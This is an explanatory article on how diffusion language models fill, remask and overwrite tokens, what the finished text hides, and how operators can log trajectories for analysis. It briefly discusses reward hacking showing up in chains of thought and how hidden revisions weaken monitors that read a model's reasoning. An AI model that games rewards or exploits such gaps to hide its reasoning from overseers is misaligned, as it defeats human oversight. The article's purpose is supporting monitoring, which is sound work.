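# Reading the intermediate steps of diffusion language models and the revisions their final text hides

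## How a diffusion language model writes and rewrites text

A diffusion language model is a neural network that starts with a row of blanks or random words and refines all of it together over a series of passes until it becomes finished text. Most language models in use today instead write from left to right, one piece at a time. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) dates the turning point for diffusion models to 2024, when small ones began to match left-to-right models in quality. Models with tens of billions of parameters followed, including the LLaDA family, Google's DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion.

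Diffusion language models are attractive mostly for their speed. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, when a left-to-right model serves a single user, the hardware spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory rather than calculating. The weights load once per pass whether the pass yields one token or 256, so a model that works on many positions per pass can finish much sooner.

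Both kinds of model handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). For a given position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, then chooses a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random with those probabilities.

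### Left-to-right text and the record it leaves

A left-to-right (autoregressive) model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. The sampler picks a token and adds it to the context, and the model then predicts the one after that. The probability of a whole text is the product of the individual token probabilities, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Generating 500 tokens takes 500 passes, and no pass changes an earlier token. Kuleshov and colleagues count this as a defect, since an early mistake stays in place and the rest of the text builds on it. The model can still correct itself, but only by writing the correction later in the text.

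The defect also makes the model's work easier to check. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer (the chain of thought), and a monitor, meaning a person, a classifier or another model, can read that reasoning for errors and misbehaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) collects the reasons this matters. Reward hacking, where a model earns the score for a task without doing the task as intended, often shows up only in the chain of thought. Monitors that can read the chain of thought do much better in tests than monitors that cannot, and several proposals for showing that a capable system is safe to deploy rely heavily on such monitoring. Written reasoning can misstate how the model reached its answer, but it includes every token the model wrote, in the order it wrote them, which is not guaranteed with a diffusion model.

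### Filling in the blanks

Diffusion language models learn by repairing damaged text. In masked diffusion, a special mask token replaces some of the words. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA this way. For each training text, they drew a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, masked each token independently with probability t, and trained the network to predict the original tokens. Because t ranges over the whole interval, the training texts vary from missing one word to missing almost all of them, as do the partial texts the network works from when it generates.

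To produce an answer, the sampler places a row of blanks after the prompt. This row, called the canvas, has a fixed length, and the model refines it as a unit. A denoising step then runs as follows.

1. The network reads the prompt and the canvas, looking both left and right, and predicts a token for every blank at the same time.
2. The sampler ranks these predictions by confidence, the probability the network gave to each chosen token.
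3. It writes the most confident ones onto the canvas.
4. It throws the other predictions away and leaves their positions blank.

A schedule determines how many predictions are kept at each step. When a step moves from masking rate t to a lower rate s, the share of blanks that stay blank is s/t. With eight blanks and four equal steps, the first step goes from 1 to 0.75, so six positions stay blank and two receive tokens. The second goes from 0.75 to 0.5 and leaves two thirds of the remaining six blank, so it also fills two. The last two steps fill the other four. Real runs differ mainly in size, and using more steps generally improves the text but slows generation.

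A committed token is one that the sampler has written on the canvas and passed to the next step. An intermediate state is everything that one step passes to the next, and the trajectory is the sequence of states from the empty canvas to the final text. For LLaDA, an intermediate state is a partly filled canvas.

In plain masked diffusion, a committed token never changes. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, call this the "failure to remask" and attribute it to the update rule, which assigns all probability to the token already in a filled position. In their example, a sentence could begin "They sell" or "She sells". If the sampler fills both positions in one step, it chooses each word independently and can produce "She sell". The model then has to generate the rest of the text around that error. Trajectories are easy to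 read in this case because tokens are only ever added. The final text doesn't show the order in which the sampler committed the tokens, but it contains all of them.

### Two meanings of "remasking"

The selection in steps 3 and 4 overwrites nothing, because no later pass receives the weak predictions. Nie and colleagues call it "low-confidence remasking", which can mislead readers by suggesting that the model briefly writes every prediction into the text and then removes the weak ones. *MDPO* (2025), which proposes a new way to train masked models, points out that LLaDA's remasking strategies score only positions that were blank beforehand. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) likewise describes LLaDA's sampler as remasking some of the newly predicted tokens.

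Other work uses "remasking" to mean something different, returning a committed token to the blank state so that the network predicts it again. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both senses within a few lines, first for predictions that the sampler defers and then for tokens it takes back. Only the second sense involves erasing a token, and only that is remasking in the strict sense, so a LLaDA run with "low-confidence remasking" switched on may contain no revision.

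A sampler needs only a small change to switch from one meaning to the other. The remedy in *MDPO* tracks the highest confidence each position has reached so far and blanks the positions where that maximum is lowest, including those that already hold a word.

### Returning a committed token to blank

Wang and colleagues give remasking its cleanest mathematical form in a sampler named ReMDM. Write α_t for the share of the canvas that should hold words at the current step and α_s for the share due after the next one. The new ingredient is a remasking rate, σ_t. The rule treats a position according to what it holds:

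- A committed token goes back to blank with probability σ_t and stays with probability 1 − σ_t.
- A blank receives a token with probability (α_s − (1 − σ_t)·α_t) / (1 − α_t), and otherwise stays blank.

Suppose half the canvas is filled (α_t = 0.5) and the schedule calls for 60 percent after the next step (α_s = 0.6). Without remasking, each blank fills with probability 0.2. With a remasking rate of 0.1, a tenth of the committed tokens go blank, which leaves 45 percent of the canvas filled. The formula then raises the probability of filling each existing blank to 0.3, which adds 15 points and restores the total to 60 percent. Because the canvas is on average as full as it would be without remasking, the sampler works on a masked model with no special training. The rate cannot exceed (1 − α_s)/α_t, or 1 if that is smaller, because above that limit even filling every existing blank would not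 reach the scheduled total. At a rate of zero, the rule reduces to plain masked diffusion.

In its basic form, ReMDM chooses which tokens to remask at random, so correct and incorrect tokens are equally likely to be chosen. One variant stores the probability each token had when the sampler committed it and remasks low-probability tokens more often. Another writes a first draft without revision, then spends some steps remasking and refilling parts of it while keeping the share of filled positions constant.

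Huang and colleagues trained the model itself to judge which words to keep. Their model, RemeDi, has a second set of layers that gives every position a confidence score, whether or not it already holds a word. At each step the sampler keeps the top-scoring positions and blanks the others, and the number it keeps rises steadily so that the process ends. In their example, the model first writes "left" in a sentence about apples and pies. Once more of the sentence is there, "left for the pies" does not fit, so the model blanks the word and refills the position with "used", which leaves no sign of "left" in the finished sentence.

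### Replacing a token outright

A sampler can also replace one token directly with another, without turning it back into a blank first. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLaDA2.1* with two thresholds. The sampler fills a blank with the network's top prediction if its probability exceeds the first threshold. It replaces a committed token if the top prediction at that position is a different token with a probability above the second. To prepare the network for this, they trained it on texts with random wrong tokens as well as on texts with blanks.

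LLaDA2.1 corrects its own tokens in order to write faster. Because the sampler can fix mistakes later, it can fill blanks at lower confidence and draft more quickly. In the fast setting, the larger LLaDA2.1 model averaged 5.93 tokens per pass across the benchmarks, compared with 3.08 for its predecessor, with nearly the same average score (72.34 against 72.43).

Direct replacement can leave a wrong word in place when no single alternative is probable enough. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) shows this with probabilities from the smaller LLaDA2.1 model. In "He felt very purple," the network gives "purple" a probability of about 0.00002, but the rest is split among plausible alternatives, including "sad" at 0.12, "happy" at 0.11 and "excited" at 0.05. None comes near the editing threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stays. Replacement can also come too early. In a question whose answer was 857, the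 sampler changed a correct "8", then at probability 0.11, to a "6" at 0.64 because the surrounding text was still incomplete. When Yao's sampler blanked the "8" and waited for the surrounding text to fill in, the network predicted "8" again with probability 0.94.

Yao therefore proposes replacing LLaDA2.1's editing with remasking. A sampler that can always remask tokens might never finish, so by default each position can be remasked only once, and a single step can remask at most a quarter of the eligible positions. Remasking need not lead to overwriting, which means ending up with a different token where the sampler had already committed one. The "8", for example, was remasked and then filled in again with the same digit.

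### DiffusionGemma and the random canvas

Uniform-noise diffusion uses random tokens from the vocabulary instead of blanks. During training, these replace some of the real tokens, and the network learns to recover the original text. Since any token in its input might be noise, the network has to make a new prediction at every position, including those that already look right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind built by further training its left-to-right Gemma 4 model, works this way and routinely revises its text.

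The canvas starts as 256 random tokens, one at each position. In each denoising step, the network takes the prompt and the canvas as input and outputs token probabilities for every position. The sampler sharpens these probabilities, more strongly in later steps as the temperature falls from 0.8 towards 0.4, and draws a candidate token at each position. It then chooses which candidates to keep.

The sampler decides which candidates to accept using entropy, −Σ p·log p, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary and is zero when a single token has all the probability. It accepts candidates in order from lowest entropy to highest and stops once the accepted entropies add up to more than 0.1. If the sorted entropies began 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.5, the sampler would accept four candidates. The first three total 0.08, so it would accept the fourth, which brings the total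 to 0.14, and then stop. This limit guards against the "She sell" problem because near-certain predictions can depend on one another only slightly. The sampler fills every other position with a new random token.

Engels and colleagues stress that the next step makes the whole selection again from scratch. The sampler redraws each position it accepted in the previous step, so the word there may change, or the position may drop out of the accepted set and receive noise. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, attached recording code to the sampler and confirmed that its commitments are not strictly final. They describe the model as masked and speak of positions that "re-mask", although the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* states that the noise is uniform. Unlike the blanks on a masked canvas, the random words on DiffusionGemma's canvas can't be told apart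 from accepted ones, so a full record also needs the sampler's list of accepted positions.

The canvas is also only part of what passes between steps. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it in the network. After each step, the model averages these embeddings at every position, weighted by the probabilities it computed. If "eight" has probability 0.6 and "nine" 0.4, the average is 0.6 times the vector for "eight" plus 0.4 times the vector for "nine". A small network layer transforms each average into a self-conditioning vector, which the model adds to the embedding of the token now at that position. These vectors start at zero and let the model use its last prediction even where the sampler has replaced that prediction with noise. An intermediate state of DiffusionGemma therefore consists of 256 readable tokens and 256 vectors that can't be read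 without further work.

The sampler can run up to 48 steps on a canvas but usually runs far fewer. It stops early once the average entropy over the canvas is 0.005 or lower and the most probable tokens have not changed since the previous step. The technical report gives an average of about 12 steps, and Engels and colleagues give a range of 12 to 16. The sampler then outputs the most probable token at each position in the last prediction, regardless of which tokens are on the canvas at that point.

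### From one canvas to the next

DiffusionGemma writes a thousand-token answer on four 256-token canvases, one after another. When a canvas is complete, the model appends it to the prompt as fixed context, which it can read but not change, and starts again on a new set of random tokens. Longer answers therefore combine both ways of writing, because the model can fill in each canvas in any order but writes the canvases from left to right. The size of the canvas, or block, determines how much of each a model does. Block sizes vary widely. Kuleshov and colleagues list 16 tokens for Nemotron Diffusion and 32 for the LLaDA family.

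LLaDA2.1 freezes finished blocks in its basic setting, but Bie and colleagues also offer an option called Multiple Block Editing, which lets the model revise earlier blocks in light of newer ones. A block that looks complete may therefore still change while the model is writing the next. The option raised scores, most clearly on reasoning and coding tasks, but made generation modestly slower.

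## What the finished text leaves out

Two runs of a diffusion language model can produce the same text through very different intermediate steps. In the constructed example below, a model writes "Paris is in France" on a canvas of four positions and makes one change per step.

| Step | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ France | Paris □ □ □ |
| 2 | □ is □ France | Paris is □ □ |
| 3 | Lyon is □ France | Paris is in □ |
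| 4 | Lyon is in France | Paris is in France |
| 5 | Paris is in France | |

In History A, the sampler starts with the last word, commits "Lyon" to the first position and replaces it with "Paris" at step 5. In History B, it writes from left to right and changes nothing. Both histories end in the same sentence, so a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell which one produced it.

### Four kinds of missing information

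The sentence leaves out the order in which the sampler filled the positions, even if the sampler revised nothing. If the sampler had committed "Paris" at step 3 in History A, the text still would not show that "France" came first.

The finished text leaves out tokens that the sampler committed and later overwrote. Yao's *Targeted Remasking* reports a case from LLaDA2.1 in which the correct answer to a reading question was the name Jon Kitna. The sampler had committed "Jon" but replaced it with "Kit" once "Kit" reached a probability of 0.57, and the answer lost its first name.

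Other words never reach the canvas. At step 1 of History A, the network predicts a word for each of the four positions, and the sampler keeps only "France". If the prediction for the first position was "Marseille", that word appears in neither the saved canvases nor the final text. Discarded predictions can include correct answers that appear partway through a run and then disappear.

Finally, the text omits the rival candidates and their probabilities. At step 3, "Lyon" might have narrowly beaten "Paris" by 0.41 to 0.39, or it might have had a probability of 0.98. The canvas shows "Lyon" in both cases. Left-to-right models lose this information too, since their answers normally come without probabilities. The other losses (the order, the overwritten words and the discarded predictions) come from writing many positions over many passes.

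### How many orders one text can have

A sampler that fills a 256-token canvas one token at a time can do so in 256! different orders, and the finished text does not show which one it used. Specifying the order takes log₂(256!), or about 1,684 bits. The text itself, drawn from a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, takes at most about 4,600 bits to specify, so recording the order could add more than a third to its size.

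Real samplers choose from fewer orders. Many complete the text in blocks from left to right. Eight blocks of 32 tokens allow (32!)⁸ orders, which lowers the figure to about 941 bits. Committing several tokens in one step lowers it further, because those tokens have no order. A sampler that always fills the position where the model is most confident, and makes no random draws, follows a single order for a given prompt and model.

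Overwriting increases the amount of history missing from the final text. Each erased token could have been almost any token in the vocabulary, so recording it takes up to 18 bits, plus more for its position and the step. A sampler may overwrite the same position several times, so the length of the text doesn't limit how much history it can leave out.

### Missing for whom?

The reader of the output, the model during the run and the operator of the model do not lose the same things.

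| Information | Reader of the final text | Network at the next step | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of filling | Missing | In masked models, which positions are full, but not since when | Must save the canvas at every step |
| Overwritten tokens | Missing | Missing, apart from their effects on the current state | Must save the canvas at every step |
| Discarded predictions | Missing | Missing in LLaDA; blended into vectors in DiffusionGemma | Must save the predictions as well |
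| Rival candidates | Missing | Missing in LLaDA; blended into vectors in DiffusionGemma | Must save the probabilities as well |

An operator can save everything from the intermediate steps, but has to set this up before the run. The probabilities take far more storage than the tokens. The tokens on one 256-token canvas fit in under 600 bytes, while a full set of DiffusionGemma's probabilities is about 67 million numbers per step.

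Samplers sometimes keep a little history that the network never receives. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026), a companion paper to *Targeted Remasking*, uses a counter for each position to limit how often the sampler can remask it. One of its detection rules also remasks a token if the token's probability has dropped sharply since the previous step. An operator could save both the counters and the earlier probabilities.

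### How an erased token keeps its influence

In most diffusion language models, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the settings. An erased token can therefore affect the rest of the run only through its remaining effects on that state.

An erased token can still influence the final text through tokens that the sampler chose before erasing it. Yao measured how strongly one word can affect the prediction of another, using the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [blank] Tower". The experiment tried four different things at X, including a mask, and recorded the five most probable words for the blank in each case. Concrete words at X changed the predictions sharply, and masking X removed the clue. If a sampler commits "Paris" at X, fills the blank with "Eiffel" and then erases "Paris", the remaining "Eiffel" makes "Paris" a likely choice when the network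 predicts X again.

This leftover influence can also produce errors. In History A, "Lyon" caused no error because the sampler added only "in" while "Lyon" was present, and "in" suits either city. In a longer sentence, the sampler might have added "on the Rhône" before it replaced "Lyon" with "Paris". The finished text would then falsely place Paris on the Rhône, and the word that caused the error would no longer be there.

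Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether such leftovers explain why a remasked position so often gets its old token back. Whenever the sampler remasked a token, they also remasked the tokens to its left and right or, in another version, the tokens committed at the same step or the next. If these neighbours had been holding the old token in place, remasking them should have led to more changes. The share of positions that returned to the same token did not fall, and it often rose. They conclude that the network's own prediction at the position favours the original token. The test covered only tokens close in position or commit time, so it does not show how much influence survives in tokens further away.

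In DiffusionGemma, a replaced token can also affect later steps through the self-conditioning vectors. After the sampler replaces "Lyon" with a random token, the vector at that position can still mostly reflect "Lyon", and the vectors at other positions reflect predictions the network made with "Lyon" in its input. The model recomputes every vector at each step, so this influence lasts only as long as each new prediction passes it on.

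A model can also take its own history as input. CaDDi (2025) conditions each step on the whole trajectory, so later steps can still use a word that the model has overwritten, although a reader of the final text can't see it.

### The canvas as working memory

In plain masked diffusion, the set of filled positions only grows. *LED* (2026), which proposes adding editing to masked models, calls this process "monotone" and treats it as a drawback accepted in exchange for masking's easier training. Remasking and replacement let the sampler free positions whose content is no longer needed, so the canvas can hold temporary work.

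Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On Powerful Ways to Generate* that when a model cannot erase, its text has to grow with the amount of computation, because every intermediate result permanently occupies a token. They prove that a masked model with room for S tokens cannot solve problems that need more than roughly S³ sequential steps. Left-to-right models share this limitation.

Being able to fill positions in any order does not help a model much, and being able to erase tokens helps more. Yang and colleagues prove that a left-to-right model with a similar architecture and padding can carry out the same any-order process if it writes each token with its position. Its text would then show the order in which the positions were filled, which the any-order model's text does not.

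Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, work out how much space erasing saves. They represent a computation as a circuit made of layers of simple logic gates, where each layer uses only the results of the layer before. The depth d is the number of layers, and the width w is the number of gates in the widest layer. A circuit with 1,000 layers of 100 gates each produces 100,000 results. A model that cannot erase can carry out this computation in 1,000 steps, but their construction gives it a canvas of 100,000 positions because every result stays in place.

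With remasking, the canvas needs only 2w + 2⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ positions, which is 220 in this example. The construction splits the canvas in half.

1. One half holds the results of the current layer and the number of that layer.
2. The network computes the next layer from these results and writes it, with its number, into the blank half.
3. The sampler blanks the old half, and the two halves swap roles.

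Direct replacement needs no second half, so 110 positions are enough. Both versions take 1,001 steps, one more than before. The canvas stores the layer number because the sampler keeps erasing results, so the number of filled positions no longer shows how far the computation has got, as it would on a canvas that only fills up. At the end, the canvas holds the last layer's results, and the other 99,900 results are gone.

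Jiang and colleagues also identify a task on which a model that can revise does strictly better. The model has to produce a random string of zeros and ones with an even number of ones, with every such string equally likely, on a canvas exactly as long as the string. A model with replacement can do this in two steps. It first writes 0 in the last position and random bits everywhere else. It then replaces each bit after the first with 1 if that bit differed from its left neighbour in the draft and with 0 if the two were equal, so the draft 1100 becomes 1010. All replacements can happen at once because each depends on only two bits of the draft.

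A model that can only fill blanks has difficulty with the last blank, because the right bit depends on whether the other bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A circuit of fixed depth with only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute this for long strings unless it is enormous. The full proof also covers samplers that fill many positions at once, and shows that no fixed number of steps is enough at every length for a model that can only fill blanks.

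### What the proofs do not show about trained models

Jiang and colleagues prove both results by building circuits by hand. The proofs show what some network could do, but they don't imply that training would lead a real model to use its canvas this way.

The result about even strings also depends on two restrictions. First, the model has no extra positions. With enough of them, a model that cannot erase can generate the same strings by writing out its working. Second, the network must be equivalent to a circuit with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Jiang and colleagues argue that current architectures meet this condition because transformers with fixed depth and numerical precision do. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, call fixed precision a strong assumption. If precision can grow with input length, the best known upper limit is a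 larger class that can count, and counting makes the task easy.

Arunachalam and colleagues extend the impossibility result to models that have some scratch space and can revise a little. In their task, the model must produce many separate blocks, each with an even number of ones. A single revision changes only one block, so if there are far fewer revisions and scratch tokens than blocks, most blocks are as hard as they would be without either. An occasional correction is therefore not enough to gain the theoretical advantage. They describe their results as entirely theoretical and think it quite possible that ordinary language models would do the tasks easily with a reasonable amount of written reasoning.

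Some trained models do use erasure. Yang and colleagues trained a model that can remask tokens and insert or delete positions. With 100 training puzzles, it solved 99.28 percent of Sudokus. A model that fills positions in any order but cannot revise them solved 89.49 percent, with five times as many parameters and 1.8 million training puzzles. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, their model learned to delete parts of the string as it went, and after training on strings of length two, it worked on strings of any length. These models were trained on specific tasks, so they are better evidence that training can produce this behaviour than that general-purpose models have it.

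### How much samplers actually overwrite

In general-purpose models so far, most erased tokens have come back unchanged. Yao ran the smaller LLaDA2.1 model on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark with 1,319 test questions, and remasked (erased) any committed token whose probability fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, only 1.2 percent of the remasked positions ended up with a different token.

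Revision still changed a fair number of answers. At the default threshold of 0.7, remasking corrected 56 answers that were wrong under LLaDA2.1's own editing rule and broke 35 that were right, for a net gain of 1.6 percentage points. The 1.2 percent figure comes from a different run, so the share of changed tokens behind these 91 answers is unknown. Both methods revise the text, and with no correction at all the model scored 86.6 percent, compared with 89.5 percent with its own editing and 91.1 percent with remasking.

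Overwriting a few tokens can matter because a single digit can make a maths answer wrong. In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao found that 79.9 percent of errors on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, consisted of correct reasoning followed by a corrupted final answer. Remasking repaired 59.4 percent of these cases. When the final text contains correct reasoning and a wrong answer, a reader cannot tell from it whether the right answer appeared at an earlier step.

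Remasking a token may also affect the rest of the text even when the same token comes back, since the network predicts the other positions without it in the meantime. Some indirect evidence suggests that timing matters. When Yao allowed the sampler to remask each position once instead of three times, the gain on GSM8K shrank from 1.6 points to 0.2. The suggested explanation is that the sampler refills some positions before the text around them has settled and has to remask them later.

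Frković and colleagues found that remasked tokens changed more often in two models with no special training in correction. They studied a sampler called WINO, which re-predicts each committed token from an extra blank position that cannot attend directly to that token, and remasks the token if its probability there is below 0.8. About 75 to 90 percent of the remasked positions returned to the same token on LLaDA, and about 80 to 95 percent on Dream, another masked model. The difference from Yao's 98.8 percent is unsurprising because the models, the thresholds and the ways of choosing suspicious tokens all differ. The rates were nearly the same for runs that ended in right and wrong answers, so the share of remasked tokens that return unchanged is a poor indicator of whether an answer is correct.

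The benefit in that study was small as well. With blocks of 32 tokens, WINO raised the best average score by about 0.4 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream compared with a good sampler that never remasks. The average gain was larger, about 3.2 points, when WINO was added to a fast sampler that decides partly at random which positions to fill, presumably because hasty early choices leave more to correct.

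The way masked models are trained is one likely reason for the many pointless erasures. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, point out that standard training scores the network only on its predictions for masked positions. The network also outputs probabilities at visible positions, but it isn't trained to give a wrong visible word a low probability. To measure the effect, they swapped single tokens in working programs and kept the programs that then failed their tests. The wrong token had the lowest probability in the program only 9 percent of the time for Dream, 18 percent for LLaDA and 15 percent for the much smaller Open-dCoder.

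Zhang and colleagues then remasked every token with a probability of 0.9 or less and let the models fill the gaps. After one round, 14 percent of the programs with a single wrong token passed their tests with Open-dCoder, and 78 percent passed with Dream. After four rounds, the rate had risen to 25 percent for Open-dCoder but fallen to 73 percent for Dream. They report that repeated remasking often overwrites correct tokens and leaves the real errors in place. An erasure in a revision history therefore doesn't always mean that the model had found an error.

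The finding applies to standard masked training. LLaDA2.1 and DiffusionGemma both learn from texts that contain wrong visible tokens, the kind of training Zhang and colleagues recommend for masked models. Yao's results fit this explanation, since the remasking rule that helped LLaDA2.1 made almost no difference on the original LLaDA (up 0.08 points) or Dream (down 0.30).

### Can the path be worked out from the text?

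In special cases, the erased draft can be recovered from the finished text. The two-step method for even strings erases its whole draft, but anyone who knows the method can reconstruct it. Each bit of the draft is 1 if the finished string has an odd number of ones up to and including that position, and 0 otherwise, so 1010 must have come from 1100. This works because every finished string comes from exactly one draft. The draft of "Paris is in France" can't be recovered this way, because the first word could have started as "Lyon" or "Marseille", or been "Paris" all along.

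Many masked models run without random draws, so someone who has the model as well as the text should be able to reproduce the whole trajectory by rerunning it with the same prompt and settings, provided the hardware repeats the arithmetic exactly. DiffusionGemma draws its tokens at random, so reproducing its trajectory would also require the same random numbers. Without them, an analyst could still compare possible histories by calculating how likely the model and sampler were to follow each one. For "Paris is in France", there are 24 orders to check if the sampler fills one position at a time and never revises. A full canvas has 256! orders, and if the sampler can overwrite tokens, the histories can also include words that are not in the final text. An analyst could then only sample plausible histories, and the most plausible one may not be the one that occurred.

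## Recording a run and measuring when each token settles

If an operator saves the steps of a run, an analyst can work out when each word settled and whether a correct answer appeared and then disappeared.

### What to save at each step

For one DiffusionGemma canvas of 256 tokens, run for the maximum of 48 steps, a thorough log contains the following.

| What to save | What it is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
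| Tokens on the canvas | Order of filling, overwritten words | 12,288 tokens |
| Positions the sampler accepted, remasked or filled with noise | Telling chosen words from noise | 12,288 labels |
| The eight most probable tokens at each position, with probabilities | Discarded predictions, rival candidates | 98,304 pairs |
| Entropy at each position | How unsure the network was | 12,288 numbers |
| Activations (the network's internal values) from one layer, if affordable | Training small classifiers to read them | About 50 million numbers, at 4,096 per position |
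| Prompt, model version, sampler settings, random seed | Rerunning the model | Once per run |

DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so most runs produce only 3,072 to 4,096 canvas tokens and 24,576 to 32,768 token-probability pairs. A run that uses all 48 steps produces 98,304 pairs, which take up about 0.6 megabytes at six bytes each. Saving the whole probability distribution at all 48 steps would take about 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

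Eight candidates per position is a sensible cut-off for this model. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma did as well on benchmarks when its self-conditioning vectors distinguished only the top eight tokens at each position. A probability cut-off of 0.03 also worked. It keeps at most 33 tokens per position, and often only one late in a run, when the other seven tokens in a top-eight list are mostly noise.

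Entropy should be recorded separately because the top eight tokens' probabilities don't determine it. If those tokens hold 90 percent of the probability, the remaining 10 percent adds 0.23 to the entropy when it is all on one token and 1.48 when it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

The log should also state whether the probabilities were recorded before or after the temperature adjustment. Suppose that, before adjustment, the network gives one token a probability of 0.75 and the only other candidate 0.25 throughout a run. After adjustment, the first token has a probability of 0.80 at DiffusionGemma's starting temperature of 0.8, and 0.94 at a temperature of 0.4. A reader of the adjusted numbers would see growing confidence even though the network's output had not changed.

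Saving the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes a rerun possible but does not guarantee an exact copy, because one different token early on can change the rest of the run. Saving the canvas tokens as well takes little storage and makes it possible to check whether a rerun matches.

Reading the log takes more resources than storing it. Engels and colleagues note that a monitor needs much longer prompts to read the intermediate predictions. At 48 steps, a record of the top eight tokens at each step has 384 token-probability pairs for every token of finished text.

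### Summary numbers and what they average over

A few numbers per step are enough for some purposes. To find the steps that matter most for training, Chen, Chen and Wang (2025) recorded the canvas, the positions the sampler had just filled, the average entropy and the average confidence margin in *Reasoning in Diffusion Large Language Models is Concentrated in Dynamic Confusion Zones*. The confidence margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities at a position, so if "Lyon" leads "Paris" by 0.41 to 0.39, the margin is 0.02.

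They also tracked how much the average entropy changed from one step to the next, as a less compute-intensive substitute for comparing whole distributions. This measure can miss a reversal, because if "Lyon" at 0.6 and "Paris" at 0.4 swap probabilities, the most likely token changes but the entropy stays the same.

Average entropy also depends on which positions it covers. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), a study of how to make diffusion models' output more varied, found that overall entropy fell steadily during a run, while entropy over the positions still blank rose and fell. The sampler fills the easy positions first, leaving the hard ones blank. For example, four blanks with entropies of 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0 average 0.85. If the sampler fills the first two and the others fall to 0.8 and 1.8, the average over the remaining blanks rises to 1.3, even though entropy fell at both. Saving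 the entropy at each position lets an analyst compute either average later.

### Three ways to look at a run

Engels and colleagues built a dashboard with three views for their DiffusionGemma experiments.

- The Summary view prints the most probable token at each position, in darker shading the more confident the model is. A heatmap beside the text has a row for each position and a column for each step, and its colours show when each top prediction stabilises.
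- The Line Graph covers one step at a time and plots each token's probability against position. A slider moves through the steps. It suits cases where the model expects a word somewhere in a stretch of text but has not yet placed it.
- The Sampling Table has a row for each step and a column for each position, and every cell lists the leading candidates.

For the constructed run in which "Lyon is in France" became "Paris is in France", the Summary view at step 3 would show a pale "Lyon", and the Sampling Table would show "Paris" as a close second. All three views display predictions, which may differ from the tokens on the canvas. Showing predictions makes sense for DiffusionGemma because its canvas is mostly random words at the start, but an analyst looking for overwritten tokens still needs the canvas record.

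### Four measures on a small example

The settling step of a position is the earliest step after which its token no longer changes. An analyst can also count overwrites, list the order in which positions first received a token, and track the centre of mass, the average position number of the filled positions. The table shows all four for the two histories of "Paris is in France", computed from the tokens on the canvas.

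| Measure | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Settling step | Paris 5, is 2, in 4, France 1 | Paris 1, is 2, in 3, France 4 |
| Overwrites | 1 | 0 |
| Order of first filling | France, is, Lyon, in | Paris, is, in, France |
| Centre of mass after each step | 4, 3, 2.33, 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 |

A centre of mass that starts near the left end and moves steadily right suggests left-to-right writing. It always ends in the middle, once the canvas is full, and replacing "Lyon" at step 5 doesn't affect it, because that position was filled before and after.

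Kendall's tau summarizes an order as a number from −1 to +1. It is the share of position pairs in which the left-hand position came first, minus the share in which the right-hand position did. History B scores +1. In History A, ordering positions by when they were first filled gives a tau of −0.33, because the left-hand position came first in two of the six pairs. Ordering them by settling step gives −0.67, because the left-hand position came first in only one pair. The two values differ because the leftmost position was the third to be filled but the last to settle.

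When a token settles also depends on whether the analyst tracks committed tokens or predictions. Suppose that in History A the network predicted "is", "in" and "France" in their positions from step 1, and that its top prediction for the first position was "Marseille", then "Paris", "Lyon", "Paris" and "Paris". The predictions for the four words then settled at steps 4, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.75, compared with an average of 3 for the committed tokens. The top prediction for the first position also changed three times, though the sampler overwrote a token only once.

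*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a position settles once its top prediction matches the final token and keeps a probability of at least 0.9 for the rest of the run. "Paris" in History A would settle at step 5 if its probability rose from 0.6 at step 4 to 0.95 at step 5 and stayed at 0.9 or above. The paper's model, Sigma, refines vectors and turns them into words only at the end, so it has no committed tokens to follow during the run. Within a block of 32 positions, it showed less left-to-right bias than masked models that fill in positions in order of confidence. Many studies call settling under any of these rules "commitment", so their step numbers are comparable only if the definitions match.

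None of these definitions can be used to identify a token's settling step during the run, because a prediction that has held for ten steps can still change at the eleventh. A live monitor can only measure how long the prediction has held so far.

### Which words settle first

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) measured when the model's predictions settled. Lu masked 40 percent of each Wikipedia passage, which ranged from 10 to 25 tokens, and had LLaDA-8B-Base fill the blanks over 32 steps. Lu ran the experiment three times, with 200 test passages and 1,873 blanks per run, and saved the top prediction, its probability, the entropy and the final-layer activations for every blank at every step.

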